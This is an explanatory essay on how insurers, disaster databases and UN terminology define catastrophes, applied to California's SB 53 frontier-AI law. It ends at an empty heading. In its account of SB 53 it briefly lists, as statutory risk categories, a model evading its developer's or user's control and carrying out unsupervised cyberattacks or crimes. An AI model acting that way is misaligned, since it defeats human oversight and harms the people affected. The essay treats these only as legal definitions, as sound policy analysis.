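# Catastrophe definitions in insurance, disaster management and national risk registers, and their use in AI law

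## What a definition of catastrophe has to settle

In ordinary speech, a catastrophe is an event that does very great harm, with no exact threshold. Insurers, disaster agencies and governments need a more precise definition because payments, relief money and legal duties depend on whether an event qualifies. Each has written definitions for its own purposes, and lawmakers have now begun to write them for artificial intelligence. The most prominent is in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

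The California Legislature didn't define a catastrophe. It defined a "catastrophic risk", and the wording, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, packs a good deal into one sentence. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material". It has to be a risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to harm above one of two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damaged or lost to a value of over $1 billion. The harm has to come from a "single incident", and in that incident the model has to be doing one of these things:

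- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something, equally unsupervised, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

A frontier model here is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.

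Anyone who defines a catastrophe, in any field, has to make six choices, and the California wording involves all of them:

1. Which harms count?
2. How much harm is enough?
3. What makes one event?
4. Does likelihood matter?
5. Who decides?
6. What follows?

### How SB 53 makes the six choices

SB 53 counts three harms: death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property. Property can be "tangible or intangible", so a wiped database could presumably qualify. A fall in a company's share price would not, because a separate clause excludes lost equity value. Part 1 of the UK's Flood and Water Management Act 2010, which covers flood and coastal erosion risk management, has a broader list. It includes harm to human health, the social and economic welfare of communities, infrastructure, and the environment, including cultural heritage. SB 53 has no general category for social welfare or the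 environment.

The list of model behaviours narrows the definition much further. Suppose a frontier model recommends a wrong drug dose, doctors check the advice, find it plausible and follow it, and 200 patients die, four times the threshold for deaths. The model did not build a weapon, humans were supervising it, and it did not evade anyone's control, so the case appears to fall outside the definition regardless of the number of deaths. The Legislature also excluded risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model working with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Laws outside AI also restrict definitions by cause. The British flood legislation excludes water from a burst main, even though it can do as much damage as water from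 a river.

A definition has to settle how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The Act's threshold of "more than 50" deaths or serious injuries starts at 51. Deaths and serious injuries are most naturally read as a single count, so an incident that gravely injured 51 people would meet the threshold even if they all survived. An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Meeting either the casualty threshold or the property threshold is enough, but nothing in the Act allows the two to be added together, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither. A definition can also set its threshold by the help a disaster calls for instead of by a number. United Nations terminology, as reproduced in *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* by Dominica's disaster office (ODM), calls a disaster small-scale if it affects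 only local communities, which need assistance from beyond their own area, and large-scale if it affects a society that needs national or international assistance.

The phrase "single incident" may be the hardest part of the definition to apply. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, steals $20 million from each of 60 banks over two months. The loss is $1.2 billion and over the threshold if the thefts count as one incident, but each theft is far below it if they count as 60. The Act has no event definition, a rule for grouping losses by cause, place and time, so a developer or a court would have to supply one. The grammar also leaves some doubt about whether the deaths, as well as the property damage, must come from a single incident. Goodwin's paraphrase applies the phrase to both, which is surely what the drafters meant.

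The words "foreseeable and material" are the only reference to likelihood, and no percentage or period of time is attached to them. The flood example below helps show what that leaves open.

The developer is the first to decide whether a risk meets the definition, and no official has to declare anything before the duties apply. A large frontier developer, one whose annual revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $500 million, writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The company then makes its own assessments and publishes summaries of them when it releases a model. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking the rules, and a judge may then have to interpret the definition. Employees apply a second, nearly identical definition, which the Legislature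 wrote into the Labor Code to protect whistleblowers and which covers foundation models generally, including those below the computing limit. CalMatters (2025), a California news organisation, reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests.

The thresholds are fairly well fixed. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The Act also doesn't adjust the one billion dollar property threshold for inflation, so that threshold, unlike the one of 50 people, will fall slowly in real terms unless legislators amend it.

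The definition mostly triggers documentation and reporting duties: the published framework, the summaries of risk assessments, regular confidential summaries of risks from a large developer's internal use of its models, and reports of certain incidents. A large developer that breaches these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not provide payments to victims or give any agency the power to stop a model. California State Assembly staff described the bill as "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

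That could change under a proposal from the Governor of California's office. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, recommends that the state gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposal is not yet law. Its trigger (the condition that sets off a legal consequence) has to be different from a count of 50 people, because an official deciding whether to switch off a running system can't wait for the casualty figures.

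### Why purposes produce different definitions

The same point holds well beyond AI. People write definitions of catastrophe for a purpose, and that purpose largely explains the six choices.

An insurer uses a definition to allocate payment. The parties to a contract will argue about money, so the wording has to specify amounts, dates and places. The compilers of a disaster database want counts that researchers can compare across countries and decades, so they need a rule that different people will apply in the same way every year. An official who declares a disaster releases aid, often before anyone has complete figures, which is a reason to allow some judgement. The people who write a national risk register rank plans for emergencies that mostly haven't happened, so they have to judge what might happen.

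A flood that ruins 4,000 insured houses and kills nobody may give an insurer a very bad year. A flood that kills 30 people in a valley where hardly anyone has insurance may barely show up in the insurer's accounts, but someone compiling a record of deadly disasters would care far more about it. Neither is wrong about what a catastrophe is. They are tracking different things, so a number that suits one need not suit the other.

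A legislature that regulates a new technology has a harder job, because it imposes duties before there is any harm to measure. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who respond too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. They say SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making developers produce evidence that can inform later policy. This partly excuses the vagueness of "foreseeable and material". If the main result of reading the phrase broadly is that a company publishes one more risk assessment, a broad reading adds little burden. The phrase would be a much weaker basis for paying out a billion dollars or shutting down a product that millions of people use.

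### Events that have happened and risks that have not

Defining an event is different from defining a risk. After an event, investigators can count the dead and add up the repair bills, though they may disagree about causes or which losses to include. Assessing a risk means judging, before any harm occurs, what could happen and how probable it is.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of possible future harm, but also uses the term to classify events that have already happened. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", and one kind is harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Because the definition describes a risk rather than an event, it is unclear how much harm this requires. Suppose a company has identified a risk that its model could help someone release a pathogen and kill thousands. Someone does use the model that way, but the attack partly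 fails and three people die. It seems defensible to say that the catastrophic risk materialised, because what the company feared took place, or that it didn't, because the risk was of more than 50 casualties and there were three.

Disaster specialists have a vocabulary for describing possible future disasters. The United Nations' *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the process that may do damage, such as a river overtopping its banks. Exposure means the people, houses and other assets in the way. *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), suggests measuring exposure by the number of people or the types of assets in an area. Vulnerability is how badly those people and assets would suffer in a flood.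 Likelihood is the chance of all this happening within a stated period.

Put some invented numbers on it. A town has 1,000 houses on a flood plain. In any year there is a 1% chance that the river floods them, which engineers call a return period of 100 years (the return period is the inverse of the yearly probability). When it floods, half the houses suffer damage of $100,000 each. So:

- the loss in a flood is 500 × $100,000 = $50 million;
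- the average loss per year is 1% of that, or $500,000;
- the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

If the town builds another 1,000 houses of the same kind on the plain, the loss in a flood doubles, although the river has not changed. If everyone moves uphill, the river still floods but there is no disaster. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* states that "Hazards do not have to turn into disasters." Raising the houses on stilts would reduce vulnerability, and a higher embankment would reduce the likelihood of a flood.

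Suppose the town council now defines a catastrophe as a flood that does more than $40 million in damage. After a flood, surveyors can add up the bills, get $50 million, and conclude that it was a catastrophe. Before a flood, it is harder to decide whether the town is at risk of catastrophe. Even if everyone agrees that a flood would do $50 million in damage, they can disagree about whether a 1% chance each year is enough to count. To define a risk, the council therefore needs a threshold for likelihood as well as one for harm, or some rule for trading one off against the other.

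British flood legislation defines risk, "as for insurance and scientific purposes", as a combination of the probability of an occurrence with its potential consequences. The United Kingdom's national risk register likewise scores likelihood alongside impact. SB 53 sets its threshold for harm with two numbers, but its threshold for likelihood is only that the risk be "foreseeable" and "material". "Foreseeable" presumably excludes what nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes the trivial. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 100,000 might both meet those tests, although the first is a thousand times the second.

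It is understandable that the drafters left out a figure. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river levels, but nobody has decades of records of frontier models helping to build weapons. Exposure is also harder to work out, because the people at risk from an unsupervised cyberattack may have nothing in common except a piece of software, while those at risk from a river live beside it and can be mapped.

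So the developer judges likelihood, and the Act gives that judgement some protection. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Two companies could examine similar models, reach opposite conclusions about whether a risk is material, and both comply with the law.

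## How insurers define a catastrophe

Most insurance definitions of a catastrophe start from the insured loss, the part of the damage that insurers pay for. After a storm, policyholders report damage, adjusters inspect it, and a fairly good figure for the insured loss is usually available within a few months. Insurers have decades of these claims records, while nobody yet has comparable records for frontier models.

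### The $25 million rule

The standard American definition comes from Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk. PCS and its predecessors have estimated losses for the whole insurance industry since 1949. According to Verisk's 2022 guide *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, PCS staff designate an event as a catastrophe and give it a number if they believe it is likely to cause more than $25 million in damage in the United States and to affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. *Catastrophe Loss Development* (Kerney 2011), a set of slides by a PCS executive, used the same definition but specified that the $25 million refers to insured property damage.

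The staff follow damaging weather across the country and ask insurers in its path what claims they are seeing. If the answers suggest a large event, they formally request data from all of their roughly 150 contributing companies. Harry White of Verisk described this process in Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*. He broke the rule into three tests, all of which an event must pass: a loss above $25 million, a likely effect on the majority of the insurance market, and a significant number of claims. "The majority of the market" sounds stricter than "a significant number of insurers", and neither version puts a figure on "significant", so much depends on the staff's judgement.

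PCS counts damage to homes, businesses and vehicles, and some resulting costs, such as lost business income and hotel bills for people who can't live at home. It leaves out all uninsured property, including public buildings without cover, and most flood losses that the federal flood insurance programme pays.

PCS doesn't count deaths either. It runs a separate service for terrorist attacks, also with a threshold of $25 million. Its staff considered the 2019 bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed more than 250 people, but did not designate them because the insured loss was too small. The service's customers want to know what the insurance industry will have to pay, so its list is not a record of the world's worst terrorist attacks.

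The condition about policyholders and insurers also excludes some very expensive events. Suppose an explosion at a single refinery costs its insurers $400 million. That is 16 times the threshold, but there is only one policyholder, so the explosion presumably doesn't count as a catastrophe. PCS has a separate service for large losses of this sort, starting at $250 million.

The $25 million is an estimate. PCS staff collect losses from the insurers that report to them and scale the total up to the whole market. In Verisk's worked example, insurers with 80% of the market for personal property report $1 billion in losses, so the industry figure is $1.25 billion. Commercial property is harder to estimate because the losses are few and large. In the same example, insurers with 58% of the commercial market report $1.3 billion. Simple scaling would give about $2.2 billion, but Verisk's figure is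 $1.6 billion, so staff evidently have to use their own judgement.

Loss estimates from Property Claim Services (PCS) can be highly inaccurate. In *A Macro Validation Dataset for U.S. Hurricane Models*, Collins and Lowe compared PCS estimates for seven hurricanes in 1983 and 1985 with a later survey of insurers. The survey total was about $2.7 billion, while the PCS total was $1.8 billion. PCS rarely revised an estimate after 60 days in that period. Its staff now keep surveying insurers after large events until two surveys in a row produce the same figure, which took four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 months for Hurricane Katrina.

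### Swiss Re's alternative routes

The reinsurer Swiss Re publishes a yearly count of the world's catastrophes in a series called *sigma*. A reinsurer insures insurers, so Swiss Re needs a view of losses everywhere, including countries where few people have insurance. An event gets into the count if it reaches any one of several minimums, which Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) gives as follows:

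| Measure | Minimum for 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Insured loss, maritime disasters | $27.4 million |
| Insured loss, aviation | $54.9 million |
| Insured loss, other events | $68.1 million |
| Total economic loss | $136.3 million |
| Dead or missing | 20 people |
| Injured | 50 people |
| Homeless | 2,000 people |

Economic loss means all financial damage, insured or not. Swiss Re would count a landslide that kills 25 people in a village with no insurance policies as a catastrophe, but PCS would not, because there would be no insured losses.

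By these criteria there were 280 catastrophes in 2025, 190 natural and 90 man-made, down from 338 the year before. In the 2025 events, 17,929 people died or went missing. The regional figures show that the casualty and economic-loss criteria include many events that a count based on insured losses alone would miss. North America had 91 of the events in 2025, with 617 victims and 80% of the world's insured losses. Africa had 31, with 1,481 victims and 0.5% of insured losses, or roughly $600 million. At most nine or so of the African events could have reached the general minimum of $68.1 million in insured losses, so nearly all the others must have qualified through deaths, injuries, homelessness or uninsured damage.

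Most of these minimums are well below the thresholds in California's SB 53, but a legal definition imposes duties, whereas adding one more event to a statistical series places little burden on Swiss Re.

Swiss Re excludes war and civil war from its count of catastrophes. It also leaves liability claims out of insured losses because they take years to settle, and it acknowledges that this understates the cost of man-made disasters.

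### What inflation does to a fixed threshold

The PCS threshold began at $1 million, according to Collins and Lowe. PCS later raised it from $5 million to $25 million, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0035-97* (1997). Because of this change, the department stopped sending insurers its own catastrophe bulletins, which were based on PCS data, in November 1996. Nine months later, its actuaries were still looking for another way to identify catastrophes.

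PCS has kept the threshold at $25 million ever since. Inflation in the United States averaged 2.52% a year from 1997 to 2025, according to Official Data's *Minneapolis/St. Paul, Minnesota prices*, so prices roughly doubled. An event that cost $12.5 million in 1997 would cost about $25 million in 2025, which means the threshold has fallen by about half in real terms.

Here is an invented example of what that does to the statistics. In 1997, homeowners' insurers in some state pay $200 million in claims:

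- $60 million for a hurricane;
- $14 million for each of two hailstorms;
- $112 million for kitchen fires, burst pipes and thefts.

Only the hurricane exceeds $25 million, so catastrophes account for 30% of claims. In 2025 the state has the same number of houses and the same hurricane, hailstorms and fires, but all prices have doubled. Each hailstorm now costs $28 million and counts as a catastrophe. Catastrophes therefore account for $176 million of the $400 million in claims, or 44%.

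Swiss Re Institute calculates that catastrophes made up just over half of American homeowners' claims between 2021 and 2025, up from less than a third between 2001 and 2005. In a note to the chart, it warns of "some bias" in the figures, partly because the $25 million threshold for a catastrophe stayed constant.

The size of this bias is hard to estimate, but it should distort the number of catastrophes far more than the total losses. Suppose that inflation has lifted 30 extra storms a year over the threshold, at $40 million each. They would add a lot to the count, but their combined losses would be $1.2 billion, a little over 1% of the $96 billion that insurers lost to catastrophes in North America in 2025. The rise in the catastrophe share is therefore probably mostly real, but anyone who cites a growing count of PCS catastrophes as evidence of worse weather should correct for prices first.

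Swiss Re avoids most of the problem by adjusting its money thresholds for consumer prices each year, which presumably explains unrounded figures like $68.1 million. Its minimum of 20 deaths needs no adjustment. Consumer prices are still an imperfect guide, since the cost of rebuilding in the United States rose by 37% between 2019 and 2025, much more than prices in general. The number of buildings exposed to disasters has also grown. Collins and Lowe adjusted for prices, the growth in property, and the spread of insurance when they restated twentieth-century hurricane losses at 2000 levels.

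At the same rate of inflation, SB 53's unadjusted property threshold of $1 billion would lose half its real value in about 28 years.

### One storm, two events

PCS needs only a loose rule for what belongs to one event. In 1998 ISO, which then owned PCS, described a catastrophe in *First Quarter Catastrophe Losses Total $1 Billion* as "a single incident, or series of related incidents". The rule about borders is tighter. If a hurricane crosses from the United States into Canada, PCS staff apply a threshold in each country, so the same storm can count as a catastrophe in one but not the other.

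The definition of an event in a reinsurance contract directly affects how much the reinsurer pays. Under a typical catastrophe contract, the insurer bears the first part of the loss from each event, called the retention, and the reinsurer pays the rest up to a limit. To establish which losses belong to the same event, the parties include an hours clause. It groups all losses from the same cause within a set number of consecutive hours, commonly 72 for a windstorm and 168 for some other perils. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts, as long as two periods don't overlap.

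Suppose an insurer has a retention of $50 million and a limit of $100 million for each event, and can use the limit twice. A storm crosses its territory over five days and causes daily losses of $10 million, $50 million, $50 million, $20 million and $10 million, a total of $140 million.

If the contract allowed 120 hours, the whole storm would be one event, and the insurer would bear $50 million and recover $90 million. Under a 72-hour clause, the storm lasts too long to count as one event. If the insurer starts the period on the first day, the first three days make one event of $110 million, on which it recovers $60 million. The remaining $30 million is a separate event below the retention, so the insurer recovers nothing on it. Starting on the second day captures $120 million and raises the recovery to $70 million, which is still $20 million less than under the 120-hour clause.

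Now make the storm two and a half times as destructive, with total losses of $350 million. The payments, with the 72-hour period starting on the first day in both cases, are:

| | $140 million storm | $350 million storm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One event of 120 hours | $90 million | $100 million |
| Two events under a 72-hour clause | $60 million | $125 million |

If a storm's losses stay within the reinsurance limit, the insurer wants them counted as one event, because a second event would mean a second retention. If the losses exhaust the limit, the insurer wants them counted as two events so that it can use the limit again. The reinsurer wants the opposite in each case. Because both sides have a financial interest in how a storm is counted, they agree in advance on how many hours a single event can span.

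An hours clause works tolerably well for wind but would be a poor fit for harm that spreads through software, and PCS uses a different test for cyber catastrophes. Verisk's guide defines a cyber catastrophe as an insured loss of at least $250 million from one malicious act or accident, or a related series of them, "regardless of time and place". Something, such as a shared cause or method, must link the acts, and at least two insurers and two policyholders must suffer losses.

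A 72-hour clause and the PCS test are both workable, but they would count the thefts differently in the earlier example of a model that robs 60 banks over two months. The 72-hour clause would split the thefts into many events. The PCS test would probably treat them as one, since the same model committed them all, and the losses would easily pass $250 million if insurers covered them.

### Return periods and capital

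Insurers can use claims to identify a catastrophe after it happens, but claims are much less useful for deciding how much money to hold for a future one, particularly if it is a once-in-a-century event. Actuaries once priced wind damage using about 30 years of claims. Collins and Lowe describe how Hurricane Andrew in 1992 made insurers more concerned about relying on such a short record, and how computer simulations came to make up for the missing data.

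Hurricane modellers estimate how likely storms of different sizes and paths are, the wind speed at each location, the damage to buildings there, and how much of that damage the policies cover. They simulate the coming year, say, 10,000 times and rank the simulated years by total loss. The 50th-largest loss is the 1-in-200-year loss, because 50 out of 10,000 is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. That is the chance in any one year, so a loss that large can occur two years in a row.

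The EU's Solvency II directive, which has applied since 2016, uses this return period to set a capital requirement. An insurer must hold enough capital that the chance of losses exhausting it over the next year is no more than 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The requirement covers the insurer's whole business, including falls in the value of its investments, so a 1-in-200-year storm is only one of the events that could exhaust the capital. The requirement doesn't limit how large losses could be in the worst 0.5% of years, so an insurer can comply even if it would then face losses fifty times its capital.

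The 1-in-200-year loss has different causes from the loss in an ordinary bad year. In 2025 no hurricane struck the United States, and according to Swiss Re Institute, what insurers call secondary perils, mostly wildfires and thunderstorms, caused 92% of insured losses from natural catastrophes. Yet *A Sharper View of U.S. Tropical Cyclone Risk* (Borman and O'Donnell, 2026) attributes more than 90% of the industry's 1-in-100-year loss to American hurricanes. An insurer that planned from its 2025 claims would underestimate its hurricane risk.

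These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Collins and Lowe cite work suggesting that a mistaken assumption about damage might throw off expected losses by 20%, and one about the chance of landfall by 200%. Likelihood is the less reliable part of the estimate even for hurricanes, which have published records going back to 1871.

### Three triggers for a catastrophe bond

Insurers also pass catastrophe risk to investors. In a catastrophe bond, investors put up money, which sits in a secure account and earns them interest. If a specified catastrophe happens before the bond matures, the insurer takes some or all of it. Otherwise the investors get it back. Everything depends on the trigger, and there are three common kinds:

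- an indemnity trigger, which depends on the insurer's own losses;
- an industry-loss trigger, which depends on an estimate for the whole market, often from PCS;
- a parametric trigger, which depends on a physical measurement such as wind speed or the magnitude of an earthquake.

Suppose that an insurer wants $100 million of protection and has to pick one. A hurricane then costs it $260 million, costs the industry $9 billion, and produces winds of 125 miles an hour. With invented but plausible terms, the bond pays as follows:

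| Trigger | Condition | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indemnity | Own losses above $200 million, dollar for dollar | $60 million |
| Industry loss | Industry losses of at least $10 billion | Nothing |
| Parametric | Winds of at least 120 mph at a listed station | $100 million |

Depending on its trigger, a catastrophe bond might pay $60 million, nothing, or the full $100 million for the same hurricane. The difference between what a bond pays and what the insurer has lost is called basis risk. An indemnity trigger nearly removes this risk, but investors have to wait for the claims and trust the insurer to handle them carefully. A parametric trigger can pay within weeks and leaves little to dispute, but a storm that ruins a town between two weather stations may not set it off.

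Using industry losses as a trigger is a compromise, since no single insurer controls the figure but it may not match an insurer's own losses. The match can be closer if the trigger counts only losses in the areas where the insurer does business. PropertyCasualty360's *Verisk Offers New Catastrophe Index* (2010) describes an index that breaks PCS catastrophes down by county and type of insurance for this purpose.

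Somebody neutral has to produce the number. When Typhoon Jebi hit Japan in 2018, the market had no independent estimate good enough to rely on. Verisk's guide says that this left investors' money tied up and contributed to disputes, and PCS started reporting on Japan as a result. (Verisk was selling a solution to the problem it describes, but the problem is easy to believe.)

### Why accumulation is worse than size

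An insurer can usually cope with one very large policy, because the contract states the most it could lose and it can share the policy with other insurers. Accumulation, when one cause leads to losses on many policies, is harder to see because each policy looks small and safe by itself.

If an insurer covers 10,000 houses, and each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year at a cost of $100,000, the expected loss is 10,000 × 1% × $100,000, or $10 million a year.

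If the houses burn down independently, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 10. Even in a 1-in-200 year, it would have only about 127 claims and lose about $12.7 million. Losing all 10,000 houses in one year is possible in principle but will never happen in practice.

Suppose instead that all the houses stand on one flood plain, with a 1% chance each year of a flood that destroys them all. Each house's chance of loss is the same as before, and so is the expected loss of $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year it pays 10,000 claims totaling $1 billion. Since a 1% chance is greater than 0.5%, the 1-in-200-year loss is also $1 billion.

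| | Independent losses | One common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a typical year | About $10 million | Nothing |
| 1-in-200-year loss | About $12.7 million | $1 billion |

To meet a 1-in-200 standard, the second insurer needs nearly 80 times the resources of the first, even though their individual policies look identical. If its premiums just covered the expected loss, it would need a century of them to pay for one flood. It is also quite likely to go 20 years without a flood, and its claims record would then make it appear to have been overcharging.

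This helps to explain why PCS considers the number of policyholders and insurers affected as well as the money. Swiss Re similarly distinguishes natural catastrophes, which generally involve many policies, from man-made disasters, which generally involve one large object and a few policies. An insurer can reduce the risk of many claims at once on houses by insuring them in many different places, since a flood in Ohio won't reach Portugal. A fault in widely used software can affect both places on the same morning, so geographic spread gives an insurer much less protection against digital losses.

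### Grading digital events

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British non-profit, has the most developed public scale for such events, which places cyber incidents in one of five categories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the Centre's analysts estimate an incident's total cost from six kinds of expense, including lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems, and disruption to suppliers. They combine this with an estimate of how many people or organisations are affected. The article describes this second measure as a number of people, but the figure reported for the Centre's best-known case is a number of organisations.

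That case is the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025. The company shut down its computer systems, and production stopped for weeks. Wells (2025) reported in Reinsurance News that the Centre estimated the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. The Centre rated the attack a Category 3 systemic event. An attack on the retailer M&S earlier in the year was a Category 2, according to TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history*.

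The bands are wide, which is sensible because the estimates are rough. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), a newsletter item from a car dealers' trade body, places the attack in the £1 billion to £5 billion band, which contains the Centre's whole range of estimates. The width mattered because the Centre published its rating in October and didn't expect a full recovery until January 2026. The cost would have had to more than double to exceed the band's upper limit.

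The Centre's rating also counts losses that the older definitions leave out. The attackers struck Jaguar Land Rover, and much of the harm reached other companies through the supply chain. PCS would count only the insured part of the £1.9 billion, and would call the attack a cyber catastrophe only if that part came to at least $250 million and was spread over more than one insurer. Swiss Re's definition of economic loss covers business interruption only when it follows directly from property damage, and excludes suppliers' lost earnings, so it would probably leave out most of the cost of the attack.

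## How disaster databases decide what to count

When a flood hits a place where nobody has insurance, there are no claims to add up. Researchers and aid agencies still want a record of it, so they define disasters by deaths, people in need of help, or economic loss, whether insured or not.

The main open record of disasters is EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters, at the University of Louvain in Belgium, launched it in 1988 to help humanitarian agencies. It holds over 27,000 entries going back to 1900, according to EM-DAT's *Introduction* (2023).

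### EM-DAT's entry criteria

EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* describes a disaster as an event that "overwhelms local capacity" and makes outside help necessary. That would be very hard to apply consistently to thousands of events, so the staff use a simpler test. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event needs to meet only one of these conditions:

- at least ten people are dead or missing;
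- at least 100 people are affected, injured or homeless;
- there is a call for international assistance or a declaration of emergency.

For old events with poor figures, the staff also accept descriptions such as "the worst disaster in a country or region".

None of the three main criteria involves money. A warehouse fire that destroyed $2 billion of goods, hurt nobody and led to no emergency declaration would not qualify. By contrast, the PCS rule for American insurers has a monetary threshold but none for deaths.

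Ten deaths is also a low threshold. A bus crash that kills 12 people qualifies, and road accidents are the largest of the database's detailed categories, with 2,937 records up to 2024, according to EM-DAT (2023).

The staff exclude some much deadlier events because of their cause. They leave out war, violence and terrorism, and they have always left out pandemics (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, *EM-DAT*, 2025), so Covid-19 is missing. They would presumably also exclude an attack in which someone used an AI model to release a pathogen, however many people it killed. An accidental software failure could qualify, but the classification has no category for software, so the staff would probably have to list it under miscellaneous accidents.

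The staff look for new disasters every day in press reports, United Nations documents, reinsurers' publications and other sources. They publish a record only when at least two sources support it. If the sources disagree, the database manager chooses a figure without a fixed rule. For example, an official report might mention 200 deaths while a newspaper quotes regional authorities who say 243 people are dead or missing. The manager may well prefer the newspaper's figure, because such a precise number is more likely to come from an actual count.

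EM-DAT's staff take the dates and area of a disaster from their sources, which don't follow a common protocol, and the database has no equivalent of the hours clause in a reinsurance contract. If a flood affects Belgium and Germany, each country gets its own record, and the two records share an identification number. Anyone who counts rows without checking those numbers will count the flood twice.

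### How the staff count "affected" people

"Affected" is the vaguest criterion. It refers to people who need immediate assistance, and Delforge and colleagues admit that it is less explicit than "injured" or "homeless".

Many reports give the number of damaged houses or families instead of the number of people. The staff then multiply by an average family size, which is five in developing countries and three in industrialised ones. If a storm damages 20 houses in Mozambique, they record 100 people affected, which is just enough for entry. In Belgium, the same damage gives only 60 people, and a storm would have to damage 34 houses to reach the threshold. The difference is reasonable, since families are larger in poorer countries.

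The staff treat vague numbers similarly. If a source mentions "hundreds" of injured people, they enter 200, and for "thousands" affected they enter 2,000. A storm that affected 9,000 people could therefore appear in the database as affecting 2,000.

The published total adds together the injured, the homeless and the otherwise affected. Someone who lost a house and someone who needed bottled water for two days each count as one person. The total gives a rough idea of how many people needed help, but not of how badly they suffered.

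### The United Nations definition

UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* defines a disaster as a "serious disruption of the functioning of a ..." that results from a hazardous event and leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. The definition sets no numerical threshold. The UN General Assembly adopted this wording in February 2017.

Capacity to cope, a community's ability to manage an event with its own resources, appears only in a note to the definition. According to the note, a disaster "may test or exceed" that capacity. An earlier UN definition was stricter, because it required the disruption to exceed the community's ability to cope. (The OECD's definition of an "AI disaster" has wording similar to the current note.)

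In a hypothetical example, a storm kills 60 people and injures 300 badly enough to need a hospital bed. It strikes either a large city or a small island state with about as many people as Dominica.

| | Large city | Island state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 10 million | 70,000 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 0.6 | 86 |
| Hospital beds | 20,000 | 200 |
| Share of beds that the injured need | 1.5% | 150% |

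Relative to population, 60 deaths on the island are equivalent to 8,600 in the city. The island's hospital can't take all the injured even if it is otherwise empty, and flying them out could be impossible because the storm may have closed the only airport. EM-DAT's staff would record 60 deaths in both cases. Under the UN definition, the storm is plainly a disaster for the island. The city as a whole would keep functioning, so its officials might call the storm an emergency. UNDRR notes that an emergency need not involve serious disruption.

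The words "at any scale" make the definition harder to apply. Suppose that all 60 of the city's victims lived in one district of 5,000 people. The district is also a community, and the storm has surely disrupted it seriously, so the storm caused a disaster there. The definition has no rule for choosing between the district and the city, so two careful officials could reach opposite answers. This ambiguity matters little when the definition is used to help countries plan together, but it would matter a great deal if a fine depended on the answer.

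The UN definition covers disasters in small places much better than EM-DAT's criteria do. If a mudslide hits a hamlet of 70 people, kills eight and leaves the other 62 homeless, the hamlet has more or less stopped functioning. The mudslide still meets neither of EM-DAT's numerical criteria, so EM-DAT would record it only if someone declared an emergency or called for international help.

### The American billion-dollar list

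The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a list of American weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. There were 27 in 2024, one fewer than the record set in 2023, and together they cost $182.7 billion, according to Skeptical Science's *The planet had 58 billion-dollar weather disasters in 2024*. Seventeen were severe storms and five were hurricanes.

Unlike the fixed PCS threshold, the billion-dollar disaster count adjusts for inflation. It includes a storm that did $600 million in damage when prices were half what they are now, because that damage equals $1.2 billion at today's prices.

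Adjusting for prices doesn't correct for changes in the amount of property in a storm's path. Skeptical Science notes that rapid growth in Texas and other southern states is adding to hail damage.

Billion-dollar weather disasters are fairly routine in the United States, which had about one every two weeks, or 27 a year. SB 53's threshold for property damage is also $1 billion, though this may be a coincidence, since it is a round number.

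### Deaths that nobody counts at the time

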